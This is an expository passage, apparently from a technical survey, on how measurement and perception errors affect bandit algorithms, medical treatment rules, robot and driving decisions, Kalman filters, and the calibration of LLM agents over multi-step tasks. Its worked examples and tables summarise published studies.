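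When the reward noise was low, both corrections did far better than the standard algorithms at the two higher error variances, and about equally well. At an error variance of 2, for example, MEB's regret was about 0.15 per step and UCB's was 0.63 to 0.70. The results changed when the reward noise had a variance of 5, the level in the real HeartSteps data:

| Error variance | Thompson sampling | UCB | Robust UCB | Unweighted correction | MEB |
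|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| 2.0 | 1.59 | 2.42 | 1.35 | 1.44 | 1.58 |

MEB was never the best here, and at an error variance of 1 it was the worst. Robust UCB, a version of UCB designed to withstand deliberate attacks on its inputs, did best in the last row. UCB did best twice, which Guo and colleagues attribute to ordinary algorithms having an advantage when input error is negligible. That explanation fits the first row better than the second. Another likely reason is that weighting and subtraction both magnify random error, and 2,500 steps were too few to average it out. For an agent with noisy rewards and little data, the uncorrected rule may be the better choice.

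### A loss that correction cannot remove

An agent that knows the slopes perfectly can still lose reward at every step. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the true state is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. One action earns a reward equal to the state, and the other earns its negative. The sensor reports +1 or −1 and has the right sign 60% of the time. Its readings average to the true state. When the state is +0.2, for example, the average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2.

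The agent's best option is to trust the sign. It still chooses wrongly 40% of the time, and each mistake lowers its reward by 0.4, so it loses an average of 0.16 per step. That adds up to 1,600 over 10,000 steps, and no amount of data about past rewards will reduce the average loss per step.

The agent's confidence can be further off than its choices. If it multiplies the true slope of 1 by a reading of 1, it predicts a reward of 1, but the actual average is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. A calibrated agent would be 60% sure that it had picked the better action.

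Jose and Moothedath (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Stochastic Bandits with Noisy Contexts*, use a benchmark that an agent can reach. Their ideal agent knows the reward model and how the noise behaves, but it also sees only the noisy reading. By that standard, an agent that trusts the 60% sensor has no regret. They show that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than √T, though the algorithm has to know the distribution of the true states.

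*Partially Observable Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2024) deals with incomplete readings and, like Guo and colleagues, measures regret against the best action for the true state. Its algorithm estimates the full state before choosing an action, and outperformed Thompson sampling that treated the partial readings as the true state in simulations.

### Intervals from data the agent collected

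MEB produces slopes but no confidence intervals. Guo and Xu (2025) derive intervals for the same kind of weighted estimate in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*. Their method requires every action to keep a minimum probability and the agent's policy to stabilize as data accumulate.

Some popular algorithms don't settle on the same policy in every run. Guo and Xu ran LinUCB, a linear version of UCB, 2,500 times on a problem with two actions whose average rewards were constant, although the algorithm assumed they were proportional to its input. After 10,000 steps, some runs had reached one policy and some another, and the weighted estimates were far from normally distributed, so standard confidence intervals would be unreliable. Misread inputs can have the same effect, because a reward that is linear in the true state may not be linear in the reading. Guo and Xu recommend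 policies whose probabilities change smoothly with the estimates, instead of jumping when one action's estimated reward overtakes another's.

Their intervals had close to the intended coverage in three simulated problems with noisy readings, when the policy did settle and each action had a probability of at least 5%. Raising that minimum improved the coverage substantially.

They also cover the case where engineers estimate the error variance from a validation sample. For the robot with 10% exploration, a sample of 500 loads would raise the standard error of the mode 1 slope from 0.034 to about 0.047. But an error in the estimated variance shifts both slopes in the same direction, so it hardly affects the comparison between modes.

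### Treatment rules based on mismeasured patients

Doctors also choose actions from imperfect readings. Spicker and Wallace (2019), in *Measurement Error and Precision Medicine*, study rules that recommend a treatment when its estimated benefit is positive:

benefit = ψ₀ + ψ₁ × X

Here X might be the severity of a patient's depression. The doctors whose decisions supplied the data saw only error-prone measurements of X, so their choices depended on the errors too. Spicker and Wallace combine regression calibration with a weighted regression:

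1. Use each patient's repeated measurements to calculate the expected true value.
2. Estimate the probability that a patient with that value would receive the treatment.
3. Weight each patient by how unexpected the actual choice was. If the probability was 0.8, a treated patient gets a weight of 0.2 and an untreated one gets 0.8.
4. Regress the outcome on the expected value, the treatment and their product.
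5. If there are several decisions, start with the last and work backwards, adjusting each patient's outcome to what it would have been with the best later treatment.

The weights give the treated and untreated groups the same average expected value. They protect against mistakes in the model of how patients would do without treatment, as long as the model of the doctors' choices is right.

In simulations with 1,000 patients each, the uncorrected estimate of ψ₁ was always biased. The correction removed most of the bias when at least one of those two models was right. It worked less well when the errors multiplied the true value instead of adding to it, or when the model of the doctors' choices was badly wrong.

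Liu and He tested regression calibration in simulations with two treatment decisions and 2,000 patients. Treatment was assigned at random, so measurement errors couldn't influence it. Even so, with one reading per patient at each decision, 95% confidence intervals calculated without correcting for the errors contained the true value only 0% to 49% of the time. After correction, they contained it 94% to 98% of the time.

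Better estimates did not always lead to better treatment. Liu and He counted how often a rule recommended the best treatment at both decisions. These are the results for the largest errors:

| Readings used to learn the rule | Rule applied to true values | Rule applied to noisy readings |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 76.6% | 63.8% |
| Average of two or three readings | 87.7% | 71.6% |
| Corrected readings | 96.0% | 71.6% |

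The correction helped a great deal when doctors would later know the true values. It did no better than averaging when they would have only noisy readings, because the corrected rule then multiplies a larger slope by a value closer to the mean. Spicker and Wallace found the same pattern. A hospital that expects to buy a better test therefore has more reason to correct its rule than one that will keep the old test.

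Both pairs of researchers reanalysed STAR*D, a large trial of treatments for depression. Clinicians and patients had each scored how severe the patient's symptoms were, and the researchers treated the two scores as repeated readings of the same true severity. The decision was whether the next treatment should include an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant.

Spicker and Wallace used data on 283 patients. When they used only the clinicians' scores, the benefit of an SSRI at the first decision depended significantly on whether the patient wanted to switch treatments. That effect was not significant when they used only the patients' scores, but the benefit at the second decision then depended on how fast symptoms had been changing. Neither effect was significant after correction.

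Liu and He studied a different outcome, how well patients functioned at work and socially, using data on 1,438 patients. They found two significant effects with the patients' scores, but none with the clinicians' scores or after correction. The correction also changed some recommendations. For a patient with severe but stable symptoms who wants to switch treatments, the estimates from the clinicians' scores favour an SSRI at the first decision, but the corrected estimates don't. However, every interval at that decision includes zero, so the data give little support to either recommendation.

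A correction widens intervals, so these results don't show that the benefit is the same for everyone. The corrected intervals may still be too narrow, because clinicians base their scores partly on what patients tell them. The two scores therefore probably share some errors, which don't show up when the scores are compared.

### Biased readings and longer sequences

Guo and colleagues list biased readings and full sequential problems as questions for future work. Bias matters because the weighted correction removes only random error. If the robot's camera also overstated every weight by 1 kilogram, the average of W² would rise from 5 to 6, and the slope would be 8 / (6 − 1) = 1.6, so the bias would cancel the whole correction. Engineers could measure a constant shift in a validation sample and subtract it from the readings before applying the correction. A bias is harder to correct if it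 changes over time or depends on the agent's actions, as when a policy learns to trigger errors in its own reward.

In a full sequential problem, an action also changes the states the agent will face later. Liu and He's method handles two decisions by working backwards from the last, but the calculation for the first decision relies on estimates of what the best later treatment would have achieved. Spicker and Wallace point out that these estimates contain some error even when the slopes are exact, because the patient's true state at the later decision is still unknown.

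Inverse-probability weights can become very large over long sequences of actions, because the usual way to evaluate a sequence is to multiply the weights for each step. With 10% exploration, a single exploratory action has a weight of 10, and five in a row have a weight of 100,000. An estimate could then depend almost entirely on one or two sequences, including any errors in their readings.

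## Carrying perception uncertainty into the choice of action

The corrections so far improve the rules and rates an agent estimates from many readings. The agent also has to make individual decisions, each based on a reading that may be wrong. To choose well, it must consider which true states could have produced the reading and what each action would lead to in each state.

### When the likeliest state suggests the wrong action

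Suppose a warehouse robot is approaching a blind corner, and its detector reports that the aisle beyond is clear. Its engineers know from past checks that a pallet blocks the aisle in 5% of such cases. The robot can keep its speed, slow down or take another route. The table shows how many seconds each choice takes, including the time to clear up after a collision.

| Action | Aisle clear | Aisle blocked | Average |
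|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 600 | 30 |
| Slow down | 4 | 40 | 5.8 |
| Take another route | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the robot plans for the most likely state, a clear aisle, it will keep its speed. The average loss from keeping speed is about five times the average loss from slowing down. Slowing down is the best choice for a robot that doesn't know which state it is in, even though it isn't the best action in either state. Keeping speed becomes the best choice only when the chance of a blockage is below about 0.7%.

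The robot may also be able to look again, which is useful only if what it sees could change its choice. If a second look always revealed the true state, the robot would keep its speed in 95% of cases and take another route in the rest, losing 1.5 seconds on average. That look is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 4.3 seconds.

### Sampling possible true states

When the true state is a number or an image, the robot can't list every possibility in a table, but it can sample them:

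1. Find the probability distribution of the true state given the reading.
2. Draw many possible true states from it.
3. Predict the outcome of each available action in every sampled state.
4. Choose the action with the best average outcome. The share of samples in which it succeeds is the action confidence.

In the earlier example of brakes that overheat above 12 kilograms, a camera reading of 11 gives samples with a mean of 10.8 kilograms. About 9% of them exceed 12, so the robot should be 91% confident that its brakes won't overheat. If it instead drew its samples around the raw reading, with the camera's full error variance, it would calculate a 16% chance of overheating.

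Step 3 tests the same action in every sampled state, whereas running each state through the robot's policy lets the action change with the state. Counting the actions the policy chooses shows how much the choice depends on the true state, but the most common action can be the wrong one. This happens at the blind corner, where an ideal policy would keep the robot's speed in 95% of the samples, take another route in 5% and never slow down.

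The model must also predict outcomes from true states. A model trained on noisy readings already allows for their error, so sampling would count the error twice. For the robot's stopping distance, counting it twice would raise the prediction variance from 4.2 to about 6.2 and make the robot less confident than it should be.

Sampling can miss rare dangers. A state with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples. If the uncertain input has only a few possible values, it is better to try them all and weight the results by their probabilities. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs* (Kheirandish, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for a network that predicts whether tuberculosis patients will be cured. One input is a cheap smear test that misses many infections. A culture is more reliable but takes about eight weeks.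 The method finds the patients whose prediction could change if the smear result were wrong. In one example, the prediction was right at every follow-up with or without the culture, so waiting for it would only have delayed treatment decisions.

### Using the network's slope

Sampling requires many runs of the network. A cheaper method measures how steeply the output changes with the input:

variance of output ≈ slope² × variance of true input

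This is how the camera's error entered the robot's prediction variance of 4.2 earlier. That result was exact because stopping distance is linear in weight. With several inputs, their contributions to the variance add up, with extra terms if their errors are correlated.

The method can fail badly near a threshold. At 10.8 kilograms, a slightly heavier load still doesn't overheat the brakes, so the slope is zero and the method gives a risk of zero, while sampling gave 9%.

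Many networks use units called ReLUs, whose response is made of straight pieces. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) explains that for a variant, the leaky ReLU, the slope method is exact as long as the error never moves a unit from one piece to another. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) compared the method with 100,000 random samples on trained leaky ReLU networks and found it surprisingly accurate, even with many layers. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024) extends the idea to whole distributions, passing the mean through the network as usual and using slopes to update the spread at each layer.

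According to *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace* (2019), errors build up in deep networks when a method approximates the mean and variance layer by layer. The unscented transform instead runs the network on a small set of carefully chosen inputs, but it needs 2d + 1 of them for d input values. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels would need 20,001 runs.

The average output can also differ from the output for the average input, and the slope method leaves out this difference. Braking distance, for instance, grows with the square of speed. If a robot's speed averages 2 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average braking distance is 6% longer than its braking distance at exactly 2 metres per second. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) illustrates the same effect with a small image classifier.

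### Planning over a belief

A belief is a probability distribution over possible states. An agent that plans over beliefs can compare actions that change the world with actions that only provide information, such as a second look. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (Senanayake, 2024) gives the example of a Mars rover that can't see the ground behind a boulder, which could be flat or contain a two-metre pit. With a single map, the rover can plan for only one of these possibilities, but with a distribution over maps it can choose a route that is acceptable in both cases.

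Calculating the best plan for every possible belief usually takes too much computation. In *Seeing is Believing*, Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025) simplify the problem by replacing probabilities with three values: true, false and unknown. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, labels statements such as "the drawer is empty" with one of these values. If an unknown fact matters to the goal, the planner includes a step to check it. The planner assumes that each observation will turn out favourably, and replans if one doesn't.

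They tested this system on three tasks built from real photographs, with ten runs per task:

| Task | Success with belief planner | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Move visible cups into a box | 100% | 100% |
| Clear objects from a closed drawer | 80% | 10% |
| Weigh sealed boxes and discard empty ones | 70% | 0% |

The strongest alternatives used the same model, GPT-4o, to plan from images, captions or labels. None used the symbolic planner, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from representing unknown facts and how much from better planning.

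The system handles missing information much better than wrong information. Its planner assumes that observations are correct, and once a fact is known, it never becomes unknown again. At the blind corner, even a mistaken report of "clear" would lead the planner to treat the aisle as known to be clear, and the robot would keep its speed.

### What ordinary network uncertainty leaves out

A common way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to compare the predictions of many versions of the network. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, creates these versions by switching off random units before each prediction. But every version receives the same reading. More training data makes the versions agree more closely without reducing the error in the reading.

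A network can also learn to predict the variance of the outcome. If its training readings were noisy, that variance includes the effect of their errors. But Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that when a network lacks an input that affects the variance, its prediction intervals can be too wide in some cases and too narrow in others.

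Suppose a rangefinder's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres in dry weather and 0.5 metres in rain, and half the training data come from each. A network trained without weather as an input learns the average variance, 0.13 square metres, which gives 95% intervals of plus or minus 0.71 metres. These intervals almost always contain the true distance in dry weather, but only 84% of the time in rain.

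Jörg Martin and Clemens Elster, in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, build input error into the network's training:

1. Choose a size for the input noise.
2. For each training reading, draw five possible true inputs around it.
3. Run all five through the network, and average the probabilities that they give to the observed outcome.
4. Adjust the network to make that average higher.
5. For a new reading, draw possible true inputs and dropout versions of the network. The average output is the prediction, and the spread is its uncertainty.

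They tested this on a curve with 300 data points and on a more complicated function of five inputs with 100,000. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value of the function:

| Input noise (standard deviation) | Curve, ordinary | Curve, corrected | Five inputs, ordinary | Five inputs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 97% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.07 | 82% | 93% | 63% | 92% |
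| 0.10 | 72% | 91% | 42% | 79% |

The corrected networks were much better calibrated, but their prediction errors were about the same on the curve and 6% to 7% larger on the five-input function.

Choosing the noise level is the main difficulty. When Martin and Elster estimated it during training, the estimate often fell to zero, so they fixed the ratio of input noise to output noise by hand. They could set it close to the true ratio because they had generated the test data. An engineer would need a validation sample or repeated readings to estimate the ratio. Martin and Elster also drew the possible true inputs around the reading itself, which suits Berkson error. For classical error, this is a good approximation only when the error is small compared with the variation in true inputs.

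### Telling a network how noisy its input is

A simpler idea is to give the network the noise level as an extra input and let it learn how to use it. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, tested this with an ordinary network and five methods for estimating uncertainty. They used a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, a small regression problem, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small clothing images.

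They trained each network at one noise level and then raised the stated noise level. This should have lowered confidence, and it clearly did for ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, and for Flipout, which learns a probability distribution for each of the network's weights. Confidence barely changed with dropout and the other methods. Results for calibration error were inconclusive.

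Training on several noise levels made things worse. On the crescents, after training with five levels, most methods gave nearly the same high confidence whatever the stated noise level.

The experiment's design may explain this. As described, each network received the original data point together with random values representing its uncertainty. If the data points themselves were clean, the stated noise was unrelated to real errors, and a network that ignored it had learned correctly. The ensembles may have lost confidence because their members had never seen such high uncertainty values and disagreed about them. A fairer test would corrupt each input by the stated amount, so that the noise level would predict mistakes.

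### Telling a driving agent when its perception is faulty

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the stated uncertainty did match the errors. In the driving simulator CARLA, an agent had to follow a straight road for 150 metres as quickly as possible without hitting anything. It could accelerate or brake but not steer. It saw the road as a coarse overhead map, and the researchers sometimes deleted the vehicle behind, one or both vehicles ahead, or all of them from this map.

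They trained three agents by reinforcement learning for two million steps each. One trained with correct perception. Another trained with faults that came and went, without being told about them. The third trained with the same faults and received a code showing which fault was present. All three then drove 60 test episodes with changing faults:

| | Correct perception in training | Faults, uninformed | Faults, informed |
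|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the route | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Average distance | 53 m | 133 m | 116 m |
| Share of actions that were braking | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Average episode length, in steps | 552 | 3,818 | 2,516 |
| Average gap to vehicle ahead | 23 m | 38 m | 29 m |

In an example episode, the informed agent adapted by closing the gap when the code showed that its perception was correct and falling back when a vehicle ahead was hidden. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that it generally completes its task faster while accounting for risks. It did cover about a third more distance per step than the uninformed agent, but it finished far less often and earned 16% less reward. Its shorter episodes are weak evidence of faster completion, because a crash also ends an episode early.

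The extra information itself can't have been harmful, since the agent could have ignored the code and done as well as the uninformed one. The problem more likely lies in the training. The researchers appear to have trained each agent only once, so another run might have reversed their ranking. The code also showed that a vehicle was missing from the map, but not where it was. Even with a perfect description of its perception faults, an agent may need more training or a better method to use it to drive more safely.

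### Separating perception from planning

When a robot's plan fails, engineers need to know whether it misread the scene or planned badly. Bhatt and colleagues score a vision-language model's perception and planning separately. For perception, they used about 3,000 labelled objects in 542 simulated driving images to convert the model's confidence into a lower bound on its chance of being right. If that bound is below 0.7, the robot takes another picture, for example after turning its camera.

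For planning, they had the model write driving plans for 400 simulated images. A program checked each plan against ten rules, such as waiting for pedestrians, and they used the results to calibrate the model's confidence in its plans. They then tested the system on 50 real scenes:

| System | Perception score | Planning score | Chance that a plan obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.842 | 0.279 | not reported |
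| With repeated pictures | 0.936 | 0.306 | 0.316 |
| Also trained on plans that passed the check | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.959 |

Better images barely improved the plans, so the main weakness was in planning. Further training largely fixed it. Filtering out unclear images before this training also helped a little. Without the filter, the chance of obeying the rules was 0.933.

Four of the 50 final plans still broke a rule. All four had planning scores below 0.7, so a robot that refused such plans would have had no violations. But that would leave at most 46 plans, too few to rule out a true violation rate of about 6%.

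An agent needs to be careful when it uses the perception and planning scores together. The program checks a plan against the objects identified in the image, so a plan can pass even though the model has overlooked a pedestrian. If perception and planning each have at least a 90% chance of being right, the chance that both are right could be as low as 80%.

The perception score can also be too high. The calibration images came from a simulator, while the test scenes came from real roads, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the test scenes. And if the robot keeps taking pictures until one passes, it will tend to select pictures on which the model is overconfident.

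### Perception-error models for driving

Engineers can test how faulty perception affects a car's decisions by simulating the perception errors directly instead of the sensors. A perception-error model takes the true positions and types of nearby objects and returns a plausible set of readings, so engineers don't need artificial camera images, which are slow to produce.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) distinguishes missed objects, false detections, wrong categories and wrong measurements, such as of position or size. In its models, error rates can depend on where an object is relative to the car, on weather and light, and on what happened in earlier frames.

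The timing of errors can matter more than their overall rate. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are isolated frames, each a tenth of a second long, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres during each one. If they are consecutive and last one second in every ten, the car covers 15 metres without detecting the pedestrian. An accuracy score that counts frames is the same in both cases. It also gives missing a parked car far from the route as much weight as missing a child in front of the bumper.

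*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses an error model to insert six types of false perception between a simulated car's perception and its controls. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models mainly sudden jumps, random noise and limited bias. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes earlier work by researchers who used error models to estimate how often an emergency braking system would fail. They argued that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the model represents the main features and probabilities of the errors.

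An error model gives the probability of each reading for a given true state. To choose an action, a car needs the probability of each true state given the reading, which it can calculate from the error model with Bayes' rule, as with the person detector's alarms. Engineers can avoid this calculation by running many simulated drives and recording how often each action succeeds after each kind of reading. These success rates estimate how confident the car should be in each action, provided that the simulated roads and errors resemble the real ones.

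### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

All of these methods depend on the probabilities they receive. Suppose the robot's perception model assigns a 0.5% probability to the aisle beyond the blind corner being blocked, when the true figure is 5%. The robot will keep its speed because it calculates an average loss of 3 seconds, but the average loss will be 30 seconds. Sampling more states won't help, because the samples come from the wrong distribution. Engineers can check the probabilities against a validation sample and adjust them, as they would any other confidence estimate.

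Even a probability that is right on average can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the model always assigns a 0.5% probability to a pallet blocking an aisle it reports as clear, and pallets do block 0.5% of those aisles overall. But the rate is 0.1% in well-lit aisles, which make up 90% of cases, and 4.1% in dark ones. The model is perfectly calibrated by the standard definition, so the robot keeps its speed everywhere. This is the right choice in well-lit aisles, but in dark aisles the robot loses about 25 seconds on average, when it would lose only about 5.5 seconds by slowing down.

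Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, give an extreme example from control theory. A system drifts away from its target unless a controller keeps correcting it. Within its working range, the perception model is exact at every position except one, where it reads zero. Its average error is therefore zero. But if the system is steered to that one position, the controller doesn't make the correction it should, and the next command can push the system out of the range where perception works. From then on, the error grows without limit. (How smaller errors build up over many steps is a separate problem.)

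They also show that an agent can safely treat readings as exact if the perception error is small at every point. For a system that follows known linear equations, the loss from doing so shrinks towards zero as the perception model gets more training samples, as long as the samples cover the whole working range.

The number of samples required grows quickly with the number of quantities the camera has to measure, such as position and angle. Halving the bound on the loss takes 32 times as many samples if the camera measures one quantity, and 1,024 times as many if it measures six.

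## Errors that accumulate over repeated readings and many steps

A robot may look at the same aisle dozens of times, and a language-model agent may take fifty steps to finish a task. The simplest way to combine these uncertain readings or steps into one overall confidence is to multiply their probabilities as if the errors were independent. When errors share a cause, as they often do, multiplying makes a robot too sure of what it has seen, but it can make a language-model agent underestimate its chance of success.

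### Three alarms with one cause

As before, someone is in the warehouse robot's aisle in 2% of checks, and a single alarm from its person detector is right 27% of the time. The odds that someone is there start at 2 to 98, and the first alarm multiplies them by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false alarm rate, 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If the errors in each image are independent, three alarms multiply the odds by 18³ = 5,832, and the robot can be 99.2% sure that someone is there.

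If one cause determines all three results, the second and third alarms are certain to follow the first, so they add no information and the right answer is still 27%.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. Suppose that in 1% of empty aisles, an object such as a coat on a hook sets off the detector in every image. All other errors are independent, and the overall false alarm rate is still 5%, so a test on single images would reveal nothing unusual. These are the chances that someone is in the aisle:

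| Alarms in a row | Independent errors | Coats in 1% of empty aisles | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 87% | 59% | 27% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 60% | 27% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 42% | 27% |

If a coat sets off the person detector every time, ten alarms in a row are weaker evidence of a person than three, because the detector would probably have missed a real person at least once in ten images.

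Engineers can correct for this by validating runs of images instead of single ones. In the example, about 1% of empty aisles give three alarms in a row, which is 80 times the rate expected if the errors were independent. The robot can also change its viewpoint or use another kind of sensor between looks, but this helps only if the new reading doesn't fail for the same reason as the old one.

### Filters that become too sure

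Robots often combine readings with a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of the true state and a stated variance for its error. For a single quantity, if P is the stated variance and R is the error variance of a new reading, the update is:

gain = P / (P + R)

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (reading − old estimate)

new stated variance = (1 − gain) × P

When the robot moves, the filter also adds some variance for the uncertainty of the movement.

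The new stated variance depends only on P and R. With R fixed, it shrinks at the same rate no matter how wrong the readings are.

Suppose a stationary robot uses a rangefinder to measure its distance from a docking station. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Each rangefinder also has a constant offset, which varies between units with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If a filter ignores the offset and starts with no other information, after 100 readings it calculates that its estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The actual standard deviation is 10.2 centimetres, so the filter's 95% intervals contain the true distance for only about 30% of robots.

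### Testing whether the stated error is right

The standard test compares the filter's actual errors with its stated ones on runs where engineers know the true state. For one quantity, the normalised estimation error squared is:

(true state − estimate)² / stated variance

The squared error divided by the filter's stated variance should average 1. For several quantities, the calculation uses the stated covariance matrix, and the average should equal the number of quantities. In a small test, the average can differ from its expected value by chance. With 50 independent runs, normally distributed errors and one quantity, a correct filter's average falls between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of tests. The docking filter fails badly, with an average of about 26.

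The 50 runs need to include many rangefinders. If they all use one unit whose offset happens to be 1 centimetre, the average is about 1.25 and the filter would probably pass, although it fails on most other units.

A related test can be run without knowing the true states. It takes the difference between each new reading and the filter's prediction, squares it, divides by P + R and averages the results. This catches a wrong value of R, but the docking filter still passes with an average of about 1, because the constant offset cancels, as it does when one repeated reading is subtracted from another.

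### Conservative corrections and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to tell the filter that its readings are worse than they are. In the docking example, raising R from 0.04 to 1.04 gives the right stated error after 100 readings, but only then:

| Readings | Actual error | Stated, R = 0.04 | Stated, R = 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8 cm | 6.3 cm | 32.2 cm |
| 100 | 10.2 cm | 2.0 cm | 10.2 cm |
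| 1,000 | 10.0 cm | 0.6 cm | 3.2 cm |

The inflated filter's uncertainty estimate is far too high at first and too low later. On a moving robot, the filter also responds more slowly to real changes in distance.

It is better to treat the offset as a second unknown, with its own standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The stated error then matches the actual error in every row of the table. Engineers need validation data from several units to estimate how much offsets vary.

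Robots can also become overconfident when they exchange estimates. Suppose two robots have independent estimates of a pallet's position along an aisle, each with a variance of 0.04. Combining them correctly reduces the variance to 0.02. If the robots then exchange their combined estimates and treat them as independent again, the stated variance falls to 0.01, then to 0.005 after another exchange, even though neither robot has taken a new reading.

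Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, prevents this double counting. It combines two estimates with weights that add up to 1:

1 / P = ω / P₁ + (1 − ω) / P₂

estimate = P × [ω × estimate₁ / P₁ + (1 − ω) × estimate₂ / P₂]

If neither input understates its own error, the result doesn't either, however strongly the errors are correlated. But when the errors are independent, the result is less precise than it could be. For a single quantity, the best ω selects the more precise estimate, so the two robots would stay at 0.04 instead of reaching 0.02.

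Covariance intersection is more useful in two dimensions. If one robot's estimate has a variance of 1 along the aisle and 9 across it, and the other's has the reverse, the method gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction. Treating the estimates as independent would give 0.9. But if both robots use the overconfident docking filter, covariance intersection passes on the filter's overconfidence, because the inputs already understate their errors.

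### Sure of every step, wrong about the task

A language-model agent reads screens, files and tool results, and whatever it reads or writes goes into the history that guides its later steps. If an agent misreads an invoice total of 1,450 euros as 1,150, it may then calculate the tax and enter the payment without further mistakes, but both amounts will be wrong. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, call this kind of process the "Spiral of Hallucination", in which later steps treat an early mistake as true.

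Asking the agent for its confidence at each step doesn't solve the problem. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that an agent can be perfectly calibrated about every step and still be wrong about its chance of finishing the task. In their example, a task has two steps, both must succeed, and one toss of a fair coin decides both results. The agent states 50% for each step, which is correct. Multiplying gives 25% for the task:

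- If both steps succeed on heads, the task really succeeds 50% of the time.
- If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ whose results have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both succeed is:

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

An early misreading usually makes several later steps fail together, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates the chance that the whole task succeeds. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, multiplying gives 60%. But if one misreading causes all the failures, all ten steps fail in the same 5% of runs, and the task succeeds in the other 95%.

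With the robot's alarms, a shared cause led to overconfidence because three alarms mislead the robot only if all three are false, and a shared cause makes that more likely. A task of this kind, by contrast, fails if even one step fails, and a shared cause concentrates the failed steps in fewer runs.

An agent can calculate its chance of completing a task by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as long as each is the chance that the step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. Perception can be one of those steps. If the agent reads an invoice correctly 95% of the time, and each of the ten steps after a correct reading succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of overall success is 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 86%. If the agent leaves the reading step out of the calculation, it will overestimate that chance as about 90%.

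These calculations assume that no step can make up for an earlier failure, but an agent that notices the wrong total and rereads the invoice may still succeed. The coin example also depends on judging each step by its own goal. Lin and colleagues point out that if a step counted as successful only when the task could still be completed, the case in which the task never succeeds would no longer be a counterexample. But to apply that label during a run, the agent would need to know whether the task can still succeed, which is what it is trying to estimate.

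### How agents' forecasts changed during a task

Lin and colleagues then measured these effects in real runs, including in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores for up to 50 steps. An expert planner calculated how far the agent was from its goal, and a step counted as correct if it didn't increase that distance. For an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the measured success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no errors, but the actual rate was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual rate was 27%. The product was too low in both cases, as the theory predicts for positive correlation.

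Agents' reports about their own steps can have the opposite effect. In a separate test with chains of four unrelated questions, the agent was overconfident about single answers, and multiplying these confidences raised the calibration error from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence about single answers had about ten times as much effect as the correlation.

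The agents also forecast at every step whether the whole task would succeed. The table compares these forecasts with actual success rates, in percentage points. Positive gaps mean overconfidence. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
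| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

Every agent became more overconfident as the run went on. Much of this is probably a selection effect, because successful runs tend to end early and those still going near the step limit are mostly failures. The agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. Gemini's figure for late in the run is based on only 13 forecasts. A single calibration score for the whole run would hide the change, and for the two Qwen agents it would average errors in opposite directions.

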